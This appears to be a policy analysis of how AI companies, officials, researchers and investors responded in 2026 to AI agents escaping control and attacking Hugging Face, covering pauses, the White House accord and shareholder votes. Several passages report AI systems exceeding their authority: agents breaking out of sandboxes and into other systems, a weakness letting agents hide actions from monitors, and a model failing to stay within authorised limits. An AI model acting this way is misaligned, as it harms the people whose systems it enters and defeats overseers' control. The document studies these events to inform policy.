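| 6 September | Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist | More confident that AI will come to improve itself | OpenAI's internal results |
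| 8 September | Coxon | Resigned from Anthropic | The companies' race towards self-improving AI |
| 12 September | Amodei | The whole industry should slow down | The attack, and AI speeding up its own development |
| 14 September | Trump | Robots will not take over | Considers the warnings a hoax |
| 30 November | Burnham | AI has reached a "tipping point" | Talks with the AI Security Institute and company heads |

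Of the people in the table, only Altman and Amodei gave the attack as a reason, and both also mentioned the speed of progress. In the podcast interview that Gold reported for CNN, Altman said that society needed enough time to "harden around these new capability levels". According to The Week, Amodei warned that within a year a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet.

Journalists often made the link between particular events and these statements themselves. Euronews' *The people building AI now want governments to slow down* (2026) presented the employees' letter as a response to models escaping control, though the letter mentioned only "emerging risks". TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* connected the chief executives' statements in September to Coxon's resignation. Each event came before the statement it was linked to, but so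 did many others, so the timing alone does not show that it prompted the statement.

Senators from both parties questioned OpenAI about the attack, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The attack got their attention, but we can't infer from this what they wanted to do about it, since a senator can be angry about a break-in and still oppose any limit on the pace of AI.

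People who already feared AI seem to have changed their views mainly about timing. Paul Christiano, who was promoting safety policies for AI companies in 2023, said in September that he now saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026). Hinton and Bengio had described a similar change three years earlier.

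### Other explanations

Faster progress might have produced the same warnings without any attack. Anthropic raised the idea of a joint slowdown in June, a month before the agents escaped. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that by September the best systems could do AI research tasks that take human experts hours or days, up from tasks that take seconds in 2023. Some staff at leading companies had handed over all their coding to AI. Only employees saw this happen every day, which would explain why so many of the warnings came from inside the companies.

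The two explanations are hard to separate because only very capable agents could have carried out the attack, but they lead to different predictions. If executives are worried about capability itself, they should stay worried even if developers fix their test environments and no agent escapes again. If they were reacting mainly to the attack, their concern may fade after a few months without another incident.

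Organised advocacy also began before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenarios of AI development, published its plan to delay superintelligence about 12 days before the disclosure, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The organisers of the employees' letter probably started before the disclosure too, since a week is little time to agree on a text and collect more than a thousand names. ControlAI had already collected most of its British signatures by then.

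The attack may have mattered most as an opportunity for people who already had a proposal. Advocacy can explain why they had a specific demand ready, but it explains less well why that demand suddenly drew so much attention, since campaigners had been warning of extinction for years. Insider.gr notes that for most of the previous two years they had seemed to be losing the argument, while public discussion centred on AI's economic effects.

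Critics such as National Review's editors suspected a commercial motive. Amodei and Altman already had that motive before July, so it can't by itself explain why they spoke up when they did. But the attack could have strengthened it, because a company has more reason to want protection from lawsuits after a public break-in. The editors also allowed that the companies might have seen troubling developments they hadn't revealed.

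Commercial interest also explains the chief executives' behaviour better than that of staff such as Coxon, who gave up his job. According to SMARTmania, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. A company that wanted to advertise its products would be unlikely to do so with an attack that its own researchers had failed to notice.

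The evidence best fits a combination of causes. Insiders were already alarmed by the pace of progress, the attack gave them a concrete example to cite, and campaigners had prepared proposals they could support. We can only guess how much each contributed. The people concerned may not know themselves, and nobody asked them to estimate the danger just before and just after the attack.

### People who were not moved

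The attack did not persuade Trump, Johnson or Vance. When companies asked for a slowdown, the Treasury replied, "We can't pause", on the grounds that China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). The attack gave no evidence about what Beijing would do. It might even make winning the race look more important, because it showed what a swarm of agents could do to an enemy's computers.

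Some researchers also kept their doubts, for reasons that a break-in doesn't address. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that predictions of extinction can't be proved or disproved. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts that AI could make a virus capable of killing everyone. He compares the task to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the model. Hacking a company takes only computers, so an agent's success at it is little evidence that AI could do the laboratory work needed to make such a virus.

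In the 2023 adversarial collaboration, sceptics said they would respond to real demonstrations. The attack was a real demonstration, but it involved escape and coordinated hacking, and the question they had helped to choose was about AI that copies itself and avoids shutdown. Asking those eleven sceptics the same questions again would be a good test of whether they meant it.

### Researchers' views after the summer

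Cybernews, an online publication, surveyed 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that had not been peer reviewed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most powerful models, another 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter wanted to keep the current pace.

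In total, about 55% of Cybernews' respondents wanted to slow down or stop, compared with the 34% who preferred a slower pace in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey. In a random sample of 103 people, chance could move such a figure by about ten points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But the two surveys recruited people differently, and AI Impacts asked which pace would make researchers most optimistic rather than what should happen. Researchers alarmed by the news may also have been more likely to answer Cybernews.

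The results on risk point the other way. Just over 40% of Cybernews' respondents put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more, while 51% of AI Impacts' respondents gave at least that chance to extinction or a similar loss of power. The wording again differs, and Cybernews limited its question to this century. But if the surveys are at all comparable, researchers became more willing to slow AI down over the summer without coming to think a catastrophe more likely.

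About 64% of the respondents found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 26% thought AI could already improve itself with little human help. Yet 38% considered malicious use by people the main danger of the next ten years, and almost half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Someone with those views could reasonably want more time to prepare for hackers and unemployment, whether or not they thought AI could cause extinction.

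After Coxon's resignation, Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about the dangers of AI, interviewed current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at the first two, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade recorded 22 interviews and had published 12 of them when SMARTmania wrote about the series. It found the participants through its own contacts and says that members of safety teams are overrepresented. The interviews show what some insiders will now say on camera, but not how common their views are or whether the summer's events changed those views.

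The Forecasting Research Institute is better placed to find out, because it asked its panel in late spring 2026, a few months before the attack became public, how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of the world's population. If it asks the same people again, it can measure how far the estimates of experts and superforecasters have moved since the attack.

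## Whether changed beliefs change what developers and investors do

The race won't slow just because the next survey finds experts more worried. It will slow only if companies train or release models more slowly, or investors stop funding faster development. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both called for a slower pace, so their companies' conduct that year is a good test of how much such a belief changes what people do.

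### Pauses and releases

A new version of Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, gave the company more freedom to race. It dropped a promise to pause development if Anthropic lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). That condition depends on Anthropic's position in the race rather than on how dangerous a model is.

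In July, right after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on tasks that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) for models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller ones.

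Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the August measures to the attack and to early evidence that Astra, OpenAI's next model, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. According to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*, Altman said that progress had accelerated and that OpenAI had committed to step in when its models' abilities began to outpace its safety work. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI insisted it was not simply reacting to the attack.

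OpenAI wrote that these measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and its new monitoring increased the computing power needed to run the monitored models by about 20%. But on 3 September, 16 days after announcing the pause, the company began releasing Astra to selected customers, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

Anthropic followed a similar pattern. On 31 August it announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It had disclosed break-ins by its models a month earlier, so those incidents are the most likely cause. The next day it released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, according to 9to5Mac's *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model, details here* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit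 on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

Four days after Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that nobody had named an upcoming model that would be delayed as a result. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, although Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had endorsed Amodei's call.

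OpenAI did stop again that month, pausing training of its most capable models after it found on 20 September that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian news report, links the decision to agents that had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer. In either case, an incident prompted the pause. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

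This pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. Some agents moved from one system to another and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

On 22 October METR and Redwood Research published the results of a review from earlier in the year, which had found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

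At the end of September, OpenAI also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The table lists these restraints and two that Anthropic announced in November.

| When | Developer | Restraint | Cause |
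|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Stopped some uses of frontier models in research | Incident |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest run | Incident and internal rule |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Halted outside hacking tests and paused riskier training environments | Probably incidents |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models | Incident |
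| Late September 2026 | OpenAI | Shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal test results |
| November 2026 to January 2027 | Anthropic | Delays pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | Internal rule |
| From November 2026 | Anthropic | Waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | View about the race |

Five of the seven restraints probably began with an incident or a bad test result, so we can learn little from them about whether anyone had come to think racing was a mistake. A company whose agents have just broken into another firm faces angry customers, lawsuits and questions from senators, which give it reason to stop and repair its systems even if its managers think talk of extinction is nonsense. Anthropic's measures in November are more informative.

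### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. It had decided to require better alignment and better protection against theft of its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

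He considered six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, the delay could use up nearly half of it. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices too. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were about to follow, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expected them to make up for part of the delay.

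The 14-day wait is the only one of these restraints that Anthropic justified directly by the speed of the race. Amodei wants to slow how quickly AI systems help to build more capable successors. For two weeks after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic's current wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it would accept if its rivals had to wait too.

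Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's blog post, is sceptical of both measures. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original pretraining schedule or will see when pretraining starts. The company decides for itself what counts as safety work during the 14 days. It also kept selling new products, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

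The public can't check the schedule, as the blogger says. But the blogger accepts that something in it probably changed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, and a false statement there could bring legal trouble. Amodei says that the outside evaluators he promised in September have begun work at the company. They could check the schedule and publish what they found, if Anthropic allowed both.

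METR, which had recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. Even if the delay stopped all progress for six weeks, a company working at twice its previous speed would still advance about 77% further in a year than it used to. Anthropic has therefore slowed down only compared with what it could have done.

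The delay also serves Anthropic's commercial interests. A competitor that stole its weights would get an expensive model for nothing, so a company that cared only about profit might postpone training to improve its security. Profit is a weaker explanation for moving researchers to alignment, although customers also want models that follow instructions.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos earlier in the year is better evidence that it will accept a loss. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that keeping the model from general release between February and June had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is Anthropic's own estimate, and Amodei gave it while defending the company's record. Mowshowitz thinks the record is mixed, because Anthropic only sometimes does the right thing when doing so sets it back in the short term.

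Amodei believes a leading company can get others to adopt safer practices, but he acknowledges that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to copy its safety practices. He thinks the copied practices don't make up for the racing, because he considers even Anthropic's far from adequate.

### The White House accord

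On 29 September, between OpenAI's second pause and its return to training, Trump and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the executives who signed as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended but did not sign.

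The signatories agreed to four layers of checks. Each company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and ensures the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent auditor or evaluator then assesses it. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes much of the text, including a promise to meet and develop common standards.

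The accord's commitments are not legally enforceable. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it created no new regulatory requirements. It also does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single way of testing models, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called it "morally binding", but the signatories wrote only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves. In December the White House announced dates for hiring auditors and adopting minimum standards, but the commitments remained voluntary.

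A company could keep every promise in the accord and still train its next model as fast as possible. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also does little for a company that would slow down if it knew its rivals were doing the same. Auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so OpenAI's auditors would not tell Google what OpenAI was training.

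The accord could still make a later agreement easier, because auditors who already know a company's systems could learn to check a limit on training more quickly than auditors new to them. Zuckerberg called the accord a significant positive step, and Amodei cites it as support for the outside evaluators he had proposed, but neither had to give up a model to sign it.

### What investors control

Investors can affect the pace of AI by withholding money, choosing directors, voting on proposals and demanding information. Their power varies by company.

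Investors who refuse to fund AI hurt a start-up that will soon run out of cash, but hardly affect a company that pays for data centres with profits from other businesses. After their results for the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year on data centres and other long-term assets, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At that rate, they would spend about $83 billion during the six weeks of Anthropic's delay, slightly more than Anthropic raised in its stock market listing, the largest on record.

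The four companies made these plans before the summer's incidents, so the figure doesn't show how they responded to the calls for a slowdown. Much of the money also pays for running existing services, not for training new frontier models. But plans of this size are hard to reverse, and investors who expect a return on the chips have reason to want them used.

Directors could do more, since a board can usually dismiss a chief executive. But large investors don't always have a say in who sits on the board. Google and Amazon have no votes at Anthropic, where the founders' special share can outvote all other shares on normal matters. Campaigners can therefore achieve more at Anthropic by persuading the few people who control that share than by persuading thousands of funds.

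### Votes on AI

American shareholders can usually put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, but most such proposals are only advisory. Until recently, a company that wanted to keep a proposal off the ballot normally asked staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, for their view. In November 2025 the staff largely stopped giving these views. Shareholders submitted about 789 proposals in 2026, compared with 951 the year before, according to EIN Presswire's *The 2026 Proxy Season* (2026). Some estimates put the fall much higher, at 40–50%.

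Few shareholder proposals pass, whatever their subject, so an AI proposal that fails has done no worse than most. Randall (2026), in *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*, reports that average support rose to 27.9% in 2026. About 7% of proposals won a majority, half the previous year's share. In the first half of the year, the only proposals that passed at the roughly 3,000 large American companies covered by EIN Presswire's *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* (2026) concerned corporate governance, such as how shareholders elect directors.

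Three recent AI proposals failed. At the Canadian e-commerce company Shopify, 86.14% of votes went against a proposal on responsible AI (McLauchlan, 2026, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*), so at most 13.86% were in favour, about half the American average. The board had called the proposal a "solution in search of a problem". Shopify's insiders hold shares with extra votes, so the result is a poor guide to what other investors thought. For example, if insiders had cast 40% of the votes, all against, support among everyone else would have been up to 23%.

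Walmart investors rejected a proposal for a report on how AI affects workers' well-being (ARY News, *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report*, 2026). Investors in BMO, a large Canadian bank, rejected one on oversight of AI. Mondaq's *2026 Proxy Season Summary* (2026) does not give the BMO proposal's vote share, but it must have been at most 24.5%, the share won by the most popular proposal at any large Canadian bank that year, which was on forced and child labour.

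None of these votes was about the race. An investor could think AI might cause extinction and still see no use in a report on well-being at Walmart. Large technology companies faced many more AI proposals, including some on capital spending, training data and the effects of data centres. The spending proposals are more relevant to the pace of development, because a company that buys fewer chips has less computing power for training. But a shareholder might support one only because she fears the company is wasting money.

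This could be an opportunity for campaigners, because a fund that doubts the profits and a campaigner who fears superintelligence can both vote for a proposal to lower spending. The fund would probably stop supporting such proposals once the profits arrived.

### What a share price can show

Listing rules give investors information but no power to slow a company down. In its prospectus, Anthropic had to warn buyers of its shares about extinction and that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", according to Tech Trenches. It also mentioned the delay to its next model. Investors bought the shares anyway, so they were evidently willing to accept a delay of about a month. That is weak evidence against the idea that investors will punish any restraint, and they might react very differently to a delay of a year.

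Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, when Amodei announced the delay more widely. The rise does not show that investors reward companies for slowing down, because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its share indexes at the close of trading that day and funds that copy those indexes had to buy. The blogger at Tech Trenches infers from the rise that the market did not see six weeks as a cost, but attentive investors had known about the delay for a month, and the price may have already reflected it.

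Share prices are also very weak evidence of whether investors expect extinction. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. If it doesn't, she expects shares in an AI company to triple in value and other shares to double. She should still prefer the AI company, because both investments are worthless to her if everyone dies. Her fear gives her a reason to spend her money sooner, but no financial reason to move it into other shares. She would have one only if she feared something that she and the market would survive, such as lawsuits, new regulation or the theft of a model.

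Campaigners who tell investors only about extinction may therefore convince them without changing where they invest. A rising share price also doesn't show that investors think AI is safe. To find out what fund managers believe about existential risk, researchers would have to ask them directly, as AI Impacts asks AI researchers. It would also help to ask whether fund managers would accept a lower return to reduce the risk, since an investor can believe the risk is real and still be unwilling to give up returns.

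Insurers have a more direct interest in smaller disasters. If they exclude damage caused by AI from a company's policy, the company has to pay for that damage itself, which gives it a reason to be careful. Insurers could also cover only developers that pass an audit. Neither method works for extinction, because nobody would be left to make a claim. Even a disaster that people survived could cost far more than a developer owns, and the developer has no further financial reason to prevent losses it couldn't pay for.

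The same limit applies to lawsuits. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with a new AI law. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough on its own.

Investors who stand to gain most from a developer's growth may also resist limits on it. David Sacks, who invests in technology companies, dismissed Amodei's call as a bid to shape the rules. His objection might be sincere, but an investor who expects to profit from faster AI has a reason to find it convincing.

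### Whether belief or incentives hold developers back

The journalist Shakeel Hashim, quoted in The Week, called the race a prisoner's dilemma in which each participant "has a strong incentive to defect". He wants governments to set a minimum standard of conduct. Vance thinks a company that fears what it is building can stop. Campaigners mainly need to frighten executives more if Vance is right, but on Hashim's account frightened executives will keep racing until someone changes the rules.

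Fear of catastrophe may not be enough to make a developer slow down alone. Suppose five developers each account for a fifth of a 20% risk of catastrophe, and each can halve its share by going slowly. One that slows down alone reduces the total risk by 2 percentage points, while all five together reduce it by 10. A developer would have to put the total risk at 100% to believe that it could achieve a 10-point reduction alone. This example leaves out how rivals respond. Slowing alone would be even less useful if they sped up to take advantage, and more useful if they slowed down too.

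Several events of 2026 fit Hashim's view. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards and made its restraint depend on its lead over competitors, although Amodei has long warned about the danger. Coxon had described colleagues at Anthropic who feared the technology but felt compelled to race. In November OpenAI said its September pause had weakened its competitive position and asked for common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't fall behind, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. Fudan University describes a report arguing that a laboratory that paused alone would lose ground without making the world much safer, so laboratories in several countries should pause together.

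All of this testimony comes from people who gain by blaming their competitors or who already wanted joint action. It is more persuasive when it matches what companies did. No leading developer is known to have stopped frontier training for more than a few weeks in 2026, and most of the restraints ended once the company had fixed the immediate problem.

But Vance has a point as well, because the companies behaved as if they had a choice despite the competition. OpenAI stopped training twice and shelved a model it could have sold. Anthropic postponed its next model even though no incident had forced it to. Companies in a close race were able to delay for several weeks, and their leaders' beliefs may help explain why they did.

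This suggests that incentives limit how long a company can hold back, while belief affects whether it uses that time, but the events of one year can't establish this. Anthropic delayed when it had plenty of money and, by its own account, a lead over competitors, so it gave up unusually little by waiting. Separating the two explanations would require a case in which a worried executive's company was falling behind, or an unworried executive's company was far ahead.

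The executives may be acting on what they believe. Amodei called for everyone to slow down together, but he thinks a complete stop is neither possible nor desirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also believes developers can build AI safely, and writes, "If we ever came to believe differently, we would stop." Releasing a new model ten days after his September essay was consistent with these views, though it did nothing to reassure his rivals.

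For someone like him, part of the obstacle is a separate belief about what competitors and China would do if Anthropic held back. More evidence of danger won't change that belief, but proof that a rival had stopped might. He has promised to stop if safe AI turns out to be impossible, but that promise is hard to rely on because he hasn't said what would convince him. Anthropic's earlier promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards was more specific, but the company withdrew it.

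If Google or OpenAI releases a stronger model before January and Anthropic still extends its delay because its safeguards aren't ready, that would be the clearest sign so far that a developer will put its fears ahead of its position in the race. If training starts in January as planned, outsiders will need the evaluators inside the company to tell them whether the safeguards were ready.
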